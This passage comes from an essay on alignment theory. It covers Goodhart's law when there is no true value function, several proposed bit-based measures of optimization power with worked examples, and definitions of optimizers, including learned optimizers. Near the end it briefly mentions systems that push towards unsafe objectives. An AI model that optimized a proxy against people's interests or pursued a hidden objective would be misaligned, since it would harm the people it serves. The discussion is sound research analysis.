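Steiner also sees a practical advantage in comparing models with each other, because we can compute the distance between two models but not the distance from a model to V. This works only for models that somebody has built. If every model of Maria leaves out her fear of lying awake in the dark, a plan can score well on all of them and still make her miserable.

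### The four mechanisms without a V

Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms all survive the change, though each loses something.

In the **regressional** case, selecting options that one model rates highly also selects for the part of that rating the other models don't share. As in the school example, if two models' ratings are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.6, an option that one rates 3 standard deviations above average will get a rating about 1.8 standard deviations above average from the other. But the same holds with the models swapped, so we can no longer tell from the shortfall which model is the proxy. Smith and Winkler's remedy of shrinking an estimate towards a prior was meant to correct an error about a true value, so it loses its original purpose too.

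In the **extremal** case, models that agree about everyday situations disagree about strange ones. Steiner gives the example of ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate one meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a planner that averages the models will choose this meal over one that all ten rate at 8. A planner that uses the median or the lowest rating will choose the meal rated 8.

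Averaging would be right if one of the ten models were true and each were equally likely to be true, since a one-in-ten chance of a meal worth 1,000 is a very good bet. Steiner's preference for staying where the models agree makes sense only if there is no true model to be uncertain about. We then have to give up the idea that extreme worlds have a definite value that we merely have trouble determining. Steiner thinks there is no "indescribable heavenworld" hidden where the models disagree, and that the notion of human preferences breaks down there. The example also assumes that the models rate meals on the same scale, and Steiner lists comparing preferences across models as an unsolved problem.

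For a **causal** failure, suppose one model scores Maria's nights by how long she sleeps and another by how rested she says she feels. The scores normally move together because sleep makes her feel rested, but strong coffee raises the second without raising the first. Under absolute Goodhart, the coffee games the measure if the goal is sleep, but is a real improvement if the goal is feeling rested. Under relative Goodhart, we can say only that the models now disagree. Steiner adds a related case in which one model describes the same preferences in finer detail than another, so a change can affect the detailed model's score but not the coarse one's.

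An **adversarial** failure requires someone with different aims. A streaming company that earns money for each hour watched wants the television to follow what Maria says at eleven at night, and it can design its programmes to influence what she says then. Under the absolute law, the company is exploiting a gap between a proxy and what she really wants. If there is no V, the company can reply that it is serving the preferences she reveals. Rebutting that reply requires a reason to prefer the morning model, which the law doesn't provide.

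### Preferences about how to be modelled

Steiner looks for that reason in meta-preferences, here meaning people's preferences about how others should interpret them. Maria may want people to judge her by her plans, or may hate it when they treat her evenings as a weakness. Few people would endorse a model of themselves in which they like sugar so much more than dancing that they should stay home and eat sugar forever.

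But meta-preferences have to be inferred too. The AI should model Maria the way she wants to be modeled, but it needs a model of her to learn what she wants. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner grants that this is self-referential and calls it acceptable. People can want an AI to reason about them in a particular way, "with no deep justification needed".

Self-reference of this kind is not contradictory, but it can have more than one stable answer. Suppose Maria says, "Don't judge me by what I do at midnight." A program that initially favors her actions over her words will give this remark little weight, because she never acts on it, and so will keep favoring her actions. A program that initially favors her morning statements will follow the remark and keep favoring those statements.

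Steiner accepts that the values a value learner ends up with depend on its starting point, and argues that some of this dependence is unavoidable. Before the AI can learn anything, somebody has to decide that it will learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution. That seems right, but it means that the designers' first choices partly determine what V was supposed to determine. If Maria objects to those choices, the program may have no way to register her objection.

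Armstrong and Steiner hold similar positions. Both think that human preferences are underdefined and that it is fine to settle on something that seems good to us. As Steiner understands it, Armstrong thinks the result has to be a utility function, because a utility maximizer would endorse its own way of choosing and other systems might not. Steiner's approach does not use a utility function, and neither do some decision rules that other researchers have proposed.

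### Whether V is absent or only hard to find

Steiner's five choices show that inferring someone's values is hard, but they don't show that there are no values to infer, just as a detective's failure to identify a murderer doesn't show that nobody did it. No simple model of a person as a goal-seeker will be exactly right, but this is true of every simple model of anything. A list of difficulties doesn't establish the more interesting claim that no such model is even close to good enough.

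The detective, however, knows what would make an accusation true, even if no one ever finds the evidence. In Maria's case, the two programs could predict the same behaviour for the rest of her life and still attribute different wants to her. Complete knowledge of her brain would help, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only behaviour, but someone would still have to decide which circuits count as wanting and which as making mistakes. Steiner asks anyone who favours a procedure for detecting true values to explain how it models humans, why that way of modelling them is good, and how it compares with reasonable alternatives. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question, because a procedure that won every such comparison would look a lot like a way to find V.

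An AI can be misaligned even if there is no fact about what people want. In the dolphin example, shredded trash is a bad result on every sensible reading of what the trainers want, even if no reading is the true one. When reasonable readings conflict, though, there is no fact about whether the AI is doing what people want. If Maria's morning and evening models were equally good, no fact would make it wrong to switch the television off.

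One can also defend the absolute law as a deliberately generous assumption, because someone trying to prove a task impossible should grant as much as they can. If optimizing a proxy goes badly even when a definite V exists, one might expect it to go no better when V doesn't exist. This argument works well as a warning to people who plan to write down a goal and maximize it, and it explains why the law is useful to writers who have no opinion on whether V exists.

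Removing V could also make the problem easier, because it changes what counts as success. Under Absolute Goodhart, an AI has to hit a vanishingly small target, and missing it is a disaster. Steiner's AI only has to land anywhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that one could reasonably attribute to people. Whether this is easier depends on how much the reasonable models of people's values agree about the futures the AI can reach.

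### Complex or incoherent

Another way to keep V is to suppose, as Dagon did in the thread under Sotala's post, that the true goal has millions or billions of terms. Manheim replied that this makes the goal complicated but still coherent. He doubted that individuals are coherent and was certain that groups aren't, citing Arrow's theorem. The theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest conditions.

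Dagon wasn't sure that anyone could tell the difference. No two decisions are exactly alike, so a person who seems inconsistent may be responding to a variable that nobody measured. Maria might have a consistent preference for television that depends on the humidity, her blood sugar and the last thing her sister said. Dagon added that any single decision can be an optimization of something.

Manheim answered that such a model is useless because it doesn't predict anything. A function with a separate term for each of Maria's last 300 evenings will fit all of them but won't predict the next one. He also thought there were good reasons to believe that human brains really are incoherent. If they are, searching for a complex function that makes sense of them would find nothing useful.

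Demski thought that each of them had a point. From a purely behavioural perspective, Dagon is right that the distinction loses its meaning at the boundaries, because any set of actions can be justified by some set of values. But humans are incoherent in a recognizable sense. They probably value things such as food and sex, and they don't always pursue them sensibly. To the extent that humans have values, those values are also highly complex. Demski saw no conflict between these statements, because people use more than behaviour to judge what someone values.

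Like the example of the stone on the hillside, Dagon's argument preserves V only by letting it be any function at all. Manheim's prediction test is a reasonable way to rule out such functions. But failing the test doesn't prove that a goal is incoherent, because it would also be nearly impossible to predict behavior from a coherent goal with a billion terms. Manheim's case against V therefore depends on the separate evidence about brains and how one interprets it.

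### When "maximize my value" is a type error

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, also doubts that people have a V, but for a different reason than Steiner, who finds too many candidate functions and no fact that picks one out. Turner thinks a person's values aren't functions of the right kind.

In Turner's account, a value is an influence on decisions. Valuing candy consists of perhaps a few thousand small rules built up over a lifetime, such as reaching for candy when it comes into view, planning to get some when hungry and candy is obtainable, and salivating on hearing the word. Each rule pushes towards some response to a situation, whereas a utility function assigns a number to an outcome. Maximizing requires a number, or at least a ranking, and the rules needn't supply either. "Maximize my candy value" can therefore be what programmers call a type error, an operation applied to the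 wrong kind of thing.

One could choose a number, such as the firing rate of the relevant neurons, and search for whatever maximizes it. Turner expects this search would find some bizarre stimulus, not candy. Conversely, someone who lost the salivating rule would still value candy in the normal way, and it would be odd to say they were now pursuing an imperfect proxy for candy.

Every behaviour fits some function, including the candy lover's. Turner argues that the function that fits the candy lover's behaviour doesn't drive it, and that the person has no reason to want anyone to maximize that function. The argument applies to some values more than others. A doctor who wants as few patients as possible to die does have a quantity in mind, and asking someone to minimize it at least makes sense, even if it is a bad idea. Relative Goodhart can also cover the candy lover, because it compares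 ratings from observers' models, and a model can rate outcomes even if nothing in the person does.

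## Measuring optimization by how unlikely the result is

If people's values needn't come as numbers, it would help to have a measure of optimization that doesn't require them to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His idea was to take the result a process achieved and calculate how likely a result at least that good would have been without optimization.

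### Counting the outcomes that would have done as well

The measure takes a preference ordering of the possible outcomes and a baseline distribution, which gives their probabilities in the absence of optimization. The optimization power of a result x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(y is at least as good as x),

where y is an outcome drawn from the baseline.

Suppose a city assigns children to eight schools by lottery, with equal chances, and one girl's parents get her into the school they rank second. Two of the eight schools are at least that good, so the lottery had a 1/4 chance of doing as well, and the result counts as 2 bits of optimization. The top school would score 3 bits and the bottom one 0, with each extra bit halving the chance of doing as well by luck. Stuart Armstrong, in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), quotes an example from LessWrong's wiki in which a solution that would take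 a million random tries to match scores log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits.

The parents never have to say how much better one school is than another, so their result is worth 2 bits whether the second school is nearly as good as the first or barely better than the third. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), count this as a weakness, because coming second seems more of an achievement when second is almost as good as first. Armstrong similarly complained that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, and that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, "is not one to fear". A commenter replied that the small improvement is due to the problem rather than the AI. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and a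 hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

The measure works with any ordering of outcomes, including one based on a proxy. If a school alters its pupils' marks, it may achieve an average score that would almost never happen by chance. That is a lot of optimization if we rank outcomes by scores, but perhaps none if we rank them by how well the pupils are educated. So we can measure optimization pressure on a proxy without saying what the true goal is, or whether there is one.

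The bits for separate achievements do not always add up to the bits for the combined result. If the parents have two children, in separate lotteries, and get both into the second-ranked school, the chance that both lotteries would have done as well is 1/16, which suggests 4 bits. But if the parents rank pairs of places by the sum of the two ranks, a first and a third choice are as good as two second choices. Then 6 of the 64 possible pairs are at least as good as the one they got, and the score is only 3.4 bits.

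An action with an uncertain result is usually scored by averaging the scores of its possible results. Parents who leave everything to the lottery then score about 1.1 bits, because no outcome scores below zero. Alex Altair, a researcher who has tried to build a general theory of optimization on Yudkowsky's idea, is uneasy about this and prefers to use the difference between two states in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). Moving the girl from the fourth-ranked school (1 bit) to the second (2 bits) then scores 1 bit, and leaving her where she is scores zero.

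### Where the ordering comes from

Anyone who chooses the ordering after seeing the result can make any process look like a powerful optimizer. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then ranks the resulting sequence above all others, the tosses count as 30 bits of optimization. The same method lets one describe a stone on a hillside as maximizing something. Altair concedes that his own framework has this problem, since one can take the path a system followed and declare it to be the ordering.

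Yudkowsky's answer is to subtract the bits needed to state the ordering from the bits it saves, much as models of a person are scored by the bits they save. Saying which of the 2³⁰ sequences the coin "wanted" takes 30 bits, so the explanation saves nothing overall. "As many heads as possible" is much shorter. If it takes 10 bits to state and the coin then lands heads 30 times, the explanation saves 20 bits overall. Even then, Yudkowsky sees no reason to say that the coin wants heads when one can say that it always lands heads. Talk of optimization is useful when an observer can't predict the intermediate steps but can predict where they will lead. Altair hoped to make the number of bits subtracted precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, but *Draft: Inferring minimizers* is an unfinished sketch that does little more than classify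 the shapes an ordering can have.

Penalizing orderings that take longer to describe rules out made-up ones, but several short ones may remain. A woman who drives to the airport has done well both at reaching the airport and at getting away from home, and we can't tell from one trip which she wanted. The penalty also doesn't help us choose between Maria's morning and evening preferences, because they are about equally easy to state.

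A high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. Yudkowsky describes the score, in bits, as a measure of how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were around, and says that highly optimized events are therefore strong evidence for one. A commenter on his post objected that the evidence also depends on how likely the result would be with an optimizer. A 10-bit result has only a 1 in 1,024 chance without an optimizer, but if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, the result is evidence that none was there.

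### Imagining the optimizer away

Yudkowsky allowed for simply counting outcomes when there are finitely many of them, which amounts to treating them as equally likely. This can give badly misleading scores. For example, a machine might have to print a whole number, prefer small ones, and print 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, the machine has hit one outcome in 10¹⁰ and scores 33 bits. If it has room for twenty, the same 0 scores 66 bits. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested another example, in which "the laws of physics hold" is ranked above a huge number of ways of breaking them. Counting outcomes then makes everything in the universe an extremely strong optimizer. With a baseline that reflects what would have happened anyway, the score is zero, because the laws of physics were certain to hold.

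So the baseline has to be a realistic account of how things would have gone without the optimizer. Abram Demski, in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), argues that this is harder than it sounds, using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, but not any single turn. You might measure how well your friend did by comparison with a car that turns at random at each junction. If there are ten junctions with three ways to go at each, and only one route arrives in time, the random car has a 1 in 59,049 chance of arriving in time, so your friend has achieved 15.8 bits of optimization.

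As a passenger, you can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive because your friend is trying to get there. To get the baseline of random driving, which nobody in the car believes, you have to forget your friend's aim while keeping everything else you know about cars and roads. Demski suspects that a written procedure for doing this would at some point need an "agency detector", which draws a boundary around the agent so that what is inside can be deleted. If so, the measure could be used to check a guess about where an agent is, but not to find an agent in the first place.

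Altair replied under the post that people do this deletion all the time and get sensible results. For example, he judges a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation. Demski agreed that people can do it but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version exists. The choice of baseline also greatly affects the measurement. If half of all typical drivers would have reached the airport in time, the drive that scored 15.8 bits earlier scores only 1 bit against this baseline.

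One way to avoid deleting anything is to compare a system with itself under other starting conditions. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), also by Altair, averages the bits gained over many starting states and scores a particular run by its difference from that average. The optimizer remains in the model, and averaging over other starting conditions dilutes its effect. Systems that nearly always succeed can get odd scores. If every marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom, a marble released at the rim gains more than average and scores above zero, while one that starts at the bottom can gain nothing and scores below zero. The measure also requires choosing which starting conditions to include and how to weight them.

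Demski's proposal replaces the artificial baseline with the observer's actual beliefs. If learning that your friend turned left would make you turn left to get to the airport, you regard your friend as aiming for the airport. He calls this endorsement. It gives a yes or no rather than a number of bits, though he hoped to rank agents by whose choice an observer would follow after learning both agents' choices.

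A commenter found a counterexample. Ann, Ben and Cal bet on a hidden coin. Ann and Ben both peek, but Ann gets it wrong one time in four and Ben one time in a hundred. Cal bets on heads exactly when Ben has made a mistake, so Cal's bet alone carries no information about the coin. Someone who knows Ann's and Cal's bets should copy Ann, and someone who knows Ann's and Ben's should copy Ben. But someone who knows Ben's and Cal's should bet against Ben whenever Cal bets on heads, so the comparisons don't form a ranking. Endorsement also makes agency depend on the observer's skill. A strong chess player won't endorse a beginner's moves, although the beginner is plainly trying to win. Demski responds by judging agency from the viewpoint of an observer with less knowledge or computing power.

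### Two buttons and a taco

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world by your standards and one that gives you a taco. By Yudkowsky's measure, pressing the first takes vastly more optimization power, though the two buttons seem equally hard to press. The measure depends only on which state you reach, not on how you got there. It can also give an enormous score to someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home all day.

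A better baseline removes most of the difference between the buttons. If a person with no preferences would press either with equal probability, then getting the best world counts as 1 bit of optimization and getting the taco counts as 0. The commenter anticipated this. A taco is unlikely by default in a desert but not in Berkeley, so a baseline that reflects the surroundings would give the right answer in both places. But to find that baseline, we would need to know what makes some things harder to get than others, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the measure.

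Even with a good baseline, the number of bits doesn't measure effort or skill. Suppose two puzzles each have a single 64-digit binary answer. One is to find the number to add to x to get z, and the other is to find the values that make a complicated logical formula true. A random guess has the same chance of solving either, so both solutions count as 64 bits. A pocket calculator can solve the first, but nobody knows a comparably quick way to solve the second for every formula. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* raised this problem and thought it made the definition useless.

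Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky accepted that bits of optimization in one domain are not intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimization across many domains. He also thought that how impressive a solution looks to a human is more complicated than optimization power and depends on what humans find easy, and that impressiveness should be defined in terms of optimization power, not the reverse. This defence seems reasonable as long as nobody uses the bits to compare abilities.

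### What a fully informed observer would see

*Probability Infects Concepts It Touches* points out that a sufficiently powerful predictor wouldn't have been surprised by the success of Tesla and SpaceX, and raises the question of whether optimization is a feature of the world or only of someone's model of it. Garrett Baker raised a similar worry in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, saying that learning more about how an agent works shouldn't make its results any less optimized.

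Altair replied that the surprise is conditional. It is how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, and it makes sense to calculate this even when you know there is one. Baker answered that to someone who knows everything, "nothing ever will be an optimizer". Another reply in the thread disputed this with the example of a robot that tidies a room. If you think the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, the robot has achieved 11 bits of optimization. Learning more about the robot doesn't reduce this number, but learning more about the room may increase it. If the chance was really one in a million, the robot has achieved 19.9 bits.

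So Baker's conclusion doesn't follow, but complete knowledge causes a different problem. In a deterministic world, someone who knew everything would know exactly how the room would have ended up without the robot, so the baseline would have a single outcome with probability 1. Anything better than that outcome would score infinitely many bits, and anything else would score zero. Scores like 11 and 19.9 are possible only when someone is unsure what would have happened.

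A later reply in the thread suggested replacing beliefs with an experiment: setting up the messy room once with the robot and once without it, and recording what happens. But if the room is exactly the same each time, it will end up the same way each time without the robot. To get probabilities between 0 and 1, the experimenter has to let something vary, such as who lives in the room, and the score will depend on what they choose to vary.

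### A state that moves up an ordering

Altair's other reply to Baker was that Yudkowsky's formula measures how much optimization is happening and was never a definition of it. In Altair's view, optimization is what happens when a system's state moves up an ordering. Similarly, we can measure an object's length, but "a thing that has length" would be a poor definition of an object.

In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair writes that the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function". It also need not reflect anyone's preferences. A space probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater moves up an ordering that ranks lower positions as better, though neither the probe nor the crater prefers anything. Altair reserves utility functions for agents, which have to choose between actions with uncertain results. He counts natural selection and gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments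 by which engineers train neural networks) as optimization, though neither makes that kind of choice.

This definition needs no baseline, so a fully informed observer could apply it. But it doesn't specify what "moving up" means for a system whose state sometimes gets worse, like a firm that loses money for three years while it builds a factory. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that requiring every step to be an improvement excludes the firm, and that comparing only the start and the end requires someone to decide when the end is.

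The definition also doesn't measure the strength of optimization. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that an ordering shows whether a path is rising, but that we usually need a probability measure or a utility function to say that one path is optimizing more strongly than another. Dovetail, the research group whose wiki contains the article, follows Altair's terminology and speaks of bits only where there are probabilities over states. Goodhart's law largely concerns strength, since it predicts what happens as people optimize a proxy harder, so applying it requires a baseline again.

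Uncertainty makes matters worse, since a ranking alone can't settle choices between gambles. Altair gives an example with five outcomes, ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action gives a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D. Another gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. He uses this example to explain why agents need utilities, and says that his own work so far covers only deterministic systems. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that nearly every interesting system is uncertain in practice. One could use bits as the values and prefer the action with the higher expected score, but that means maximizing an expected reward, which the ordering was meant to make unnecessary.

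If the five outcomes are equally likely in the baseline, the gamble on B and D has an expected score of 1.02 bits and the gamble on A and E has 1.39. If the baseline instead gives A a probability of 80 per cent and each of the others 5 per cent, the gamble on B and D scores 3.02 bits and the gamble on A and E scores 2.59. The ranking reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed. The score in bits therefore works like a utility function in which the baseline probabilities set the gaps between outcomes.

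### Six requirements and what they leave

In the 1940s Claude Shannon turned the vague notion of information into a quantity measured in bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to do the same for optimization, using utilities as well as rankings. In August 2023, three months after *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, they set out requirements for such a measure. Over a finite set of outcomes, it should give a score for any baseline b, any distribution a that an action achieves, and any utility function u.

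1. Continuity: small changes in b, a or u change the score only slightly.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Invariance under translation: adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if a and b have the same expected utility, the score is 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two achieved distributions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
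6. Convex-linearity: if a coin toss decides which of two distributions one gets, the score is the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird". This is informal. It should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't, and it shouldn't change wildly because of an outcome that never happens.

The two invariance requirements are there because utilities have no natural unit or zero. Convex-linearity lets each outcome have its own score, so that the score of a distribution is the average of its outcomes' scores, just as Shannon's entropy is the average information in a message.

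Their Proposition 1 says that the six formal requirements hold exactly when the score is the expectation, under a, of a rescaled copy of u, shifted so that its expectation under b is zero. In other words,

OP(b, a, u) = (Eₐ[u] − E_b[u]) / s,

where Eₐ and E_b are expectations under the achieved distribution and the baseline. The unit s is a positive number that may depend on b and u. It doubles when all the utilities double, and doesn't change when they all rise by the same amount.

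The proof starts from convex-linearity, which makes the score of a the average of the scores f(x) that the separate outcomes would get if they were certain. Strict monotonicity means that averages of f rank distributions in the same order as averages of u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that f = c·u + d with c positive. The baseline's score must be zero, so d = −c·E_b[u]. Substituting this gives the formula with s = 1/c, and the invariance requirements make s scale with the units of u. Conversely, any score of this form with s continuous meets all six requirements.

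Read literally, though, three of the requirements contradict each other. Suppose action a has a higher expected utility than action a′ under u, so a scores higher. If we repeatedly halve all the utilities, scale invariance keeps both scores the same, while the utilities approach zero for every outcome. By continuity, a must still score higher than a′ when every outcome has zero utility. But the same argument starting from −u, which reverses the ranking, shows that a′ must score higher than a under the same all-zero function, so no measure can meet all three requirements.

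Excluding constant utility functions, which assign every outcome the same utility, fixes the problem. At least one measure then meets all six requirements, with s equal to the difference between the highest and lowest utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's illustration instead divides by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This doesn't quite work, because the difference is negative for any utility function that ranks those outcomes in the opposite order.

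They present the result as an impossibility because the six requirements "sort of just recapitulate expected utility", and a measure that does that isn't interesting. But the seventh requirement is informal, so this is a judgment, not a theorem. They say a subtler choice of s might still give useful results, and call the result moderately strong evidence.

The choice of s matters. If s is the gap between the best and worst utilities, adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening makes every score tiny, which is the kind of weirdness they wanted to avoid. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had suggested counting standard deviations of utility under the baseline. This quantity may not be deep, but it hardly seems weird. It ignores impossible catastrophes, and it meets all six requirements as long as the baseline gives every outcome some chance and u isn't constant.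 The school example, in which a pupil with 90 marks is three standard deviations above average, uses the same measure.

One can also reject the requirements. A reader asked why a measure should follow expected utility at all. Someone who wants to maximize income can take a menial job, or can successfully rob someone at gunpoint for less money, and it isn't obvious that the robbery takes less optimization. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel saw the appeal of measuring difficulty, but thought one might want to credit only useful optimization.

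### Where the ranking-based measure goes wrong

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, and it fails three of the six requirements: continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, and strict monotonicity. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's counterexample to strict monotonicity has three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with probability 1/3 in the baseline.

| What the action achieves | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure |
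|---|---|---|
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.585 bits |
| An even chance of the best and the worst | 2 | 0.792 bits |
| The baseline, unchanged | 2.33 | 0.723 bits |

The chance of doing at least as well as the middle outcome is 2/3, so securing it scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.585 bits. The best outcome scores log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits and the worst scores 0, so an even gamble between them averages 0.792 bits. The gamble therefore scores highest, followed by doing nothing and then securing the middle outcome. Yet the gamble has lower expected utility than securing the middle outcome, and it leaves things worse than doing nothing.

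This order would be right if the middle outcome were worth 1 instead of 3, because the gamble would then have twice the expected utility. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same scores in both cases, since the ranking is the same. Someone with only a ranking has no grounds for calling those scores wrong. The counterexample is a reason not to use average bits to guide people who do have utilities.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had tried to include the utilities. They measured each outcome's utility from the worst possible outcome, and replaced the probability of doing as well with the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. The best outcome in the example then has a share of 4/7, for 0.81 bits. They wrote in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that they gave this up because adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could make the score arbitrarily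 low. Such an outcome does distort the score, but it raises it instead. With an added impossible outcome of utility −1,000, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits, almost exactly Yudkowsky's figure. Next to 1,000, the differences between 0, 3 and 4 are too small to matter, so the measure behaves as if it used only the ranking.

### The smallest change that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, who with Manheim distinguished the four Goodhart mechanisms, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts from a neutral notion of how much an action disturbs the world. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that minimum does not add to the score.

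For the disturbance, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence of q from the baseline b is

D(b‖q) = Σ b(x) · log₂(b(x)/q(x)),

summed over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two are the same, and it generally changes if b and q swap places. To score an action, one looks through all distributions q with at least the action's expected utility and takes the smallest D(b‖q). If the action made things worse than the baseline, its score is negative, and its size is the smallest divergence needed to get from the achieved distribution back to something as good as the baseline.

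In the three-outcome example, securing the middle outcome gives an expected utility of 3. The nearest distribution to the baseline that does as well has probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Its divergence is (1/3)(log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂ (2/3)), or 0.14 bits. The gamble on the extremes has a lower expected utility than the baseline and scores −0.02 bits, so the measure now ranks the two options in the same order as expected utility.

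Garrabrant's measure also meets the other formal requirements, again if we leave out constant utility functions. But it gives an infinite score to an action that makes the best outcome certain. The only distribution q with an expected utility of 4 assigns zero probability to the other two outcomes, while the baseline b assigns 1/3 to each, so the formula divides 1/3 by zero. If b and q were swapped in the formula, the score would be log₂ 3, the same as Yudkowsky's.

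The score can be infinite because the measure keeps rewarding greater reliability. Suppose there are only two outcomes, equally likely in the baseline. An action that gets the better one 99.9 per cent of the time scores about 4 bits, and one that fails only once in a million tries scores about 9. Each further thousandfold cut in the failure rate adds about 5 bits, without limit. Yudkowsky's measure never gives more than 1 bit here. Someone designing an aircraft might prefer a scale that gives reliability this much weight. It would be a strange scale for the parents, who would get an infinite score for securing the top school whether there were eight schools or two.

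The same case shows why we have to give up convex-linearity. The baseline scores 0 and certainty of the best outcome scores infinity. If scores averaged, an even chance of each would also score infinity, but its score is finite. We therefore can't assign each outcome its own number of bits and average them. In Shannon's terms, the measure has a counterpart to entropy but none to the information content of a single message.

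The measure also doesn't avoid utilities the way Yudkowsky's does. It never uses the size of a utility, but it requires knowing which of two gambles is better, and the parents' ranking of the schools isn't enough to determine that.

### Utility as the length of a description

In 2021, John Wentworth proposed another way to convert utilities into bits. A code can give some states of the world shorter descriptions than others, and the best code for a probability distribution q describes a state x in −log₂ q(x) bits. Wentworth showed that for any utility function over finitely many outcomes, there is a distribution q for which maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length. In this sense, someone who builds a house is trying to make the world easy to describe in a code that has a short description for houses.

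In base 2, the distribution is q(x) = 2^u(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description length is then log₂ Z − u(x). Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, each additional unit of utility shortens the description by one bit.

For utilities 0, 3 and 4, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Moving from the worst outcome to the middle one saves 3 bits, which is the difference in utility. If we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the preferences stay the same, but the same move now saves 6 bits. The number of bits saved therefore depends on the unit of utility we started with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is real but that it gives no useful way to measure optimization in bits.

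A commenter suggested that real systems might provide a unit of utility, because they don't always choose the best option. Maria doesn't either in the model of her evenings, where the odds are e^(βΔ). But her choices reveal only the product βΔ, because doubling all her utilities and halving β would not change her behaviour.

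## Defining optimization by what a system does

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used a bottle cap as an example against any definition on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is met better than it would be with the system missing or randomly scrambled. A screw cap can keep water in a bottle for months, and without it the water would probably evaporate or spill. If we rank outcomes by how much water is left, the cap does a good deal of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure, even though it is only a piece of plastic that somebody made in the right shape.

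Yudkowsky's answer about the coin that always lands heads also applies here, since the cap is easy to predict without assuming it has a goal. The answer is weaker against Filan's other example, the human liver, because livers are complicated. A working liver raises its owner's bank balance far above what it would otherwise be, since people whose livers fail soon stop earning money, but it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimizing for money.

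The test can also reject a real optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines trying hard to win a game of Go. Unknown to Filan, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind Filan, ready to take over if Filan plays really badly or drops dead. Removing Filan would make Filan's side more likely to win, so by this test Filan isn't optimizing to win. A commenter replied that Filan may be optimizing for something slightly different, such as winning unaided. Even if so, someone has to choose the goal to suit the player before the test gives the right answer.

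### Searching for the best option

Perhaps we should define optimization by the algorithm a system runs rather than the results it gets. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) takes this approach. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it.

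Gradient descent qualifies as an optimizer, since it searches for settings of a neural network that score well on a stated objective. So does a program that compares possible plans. A bottle cap doesn't, because it runs no algorithm. Its designer searched through possible shapes and picked one that worked, so the cap is a product of optimization. Most neural networks that classify images are also products of optimization but not optimizers themselves.

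This definition also keeps a stone from counting as an optimizer just because it can be described as perfectly maximizing whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues accept that any object has a "behavioral objective" of this kind, and that a bottle cap's is to behave like a bottle cap. But nothing inside the cap represents that objective or uses it to compare alternatives.

The definition excludes some very effective systems. Suppose someone uses a chess program to work out a reply to every possible position, then prints the replies in an enormous table. (Such tables exist for endings with only a few pieces left.) A player who follows the table makes exactly the moves the program would have made, but only the program counts as an optimizer. That distinction seems right for predicting what would happen if the rules changed, since the program could search again and the table would be useless,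 but it doesn't affect how hard either is to beat under the current rules.

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about plants, which they think follow rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. They treat evolution itself as an optimizer that selects for reproductive fitness, though only "to a first approximation". Nothing in nature stores a fitness function and evaluates organisms against it, so natural selection meets the definition only loosely. They also concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to push consistently towards an unsafe objective, which is what worries them.

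### Selection and control

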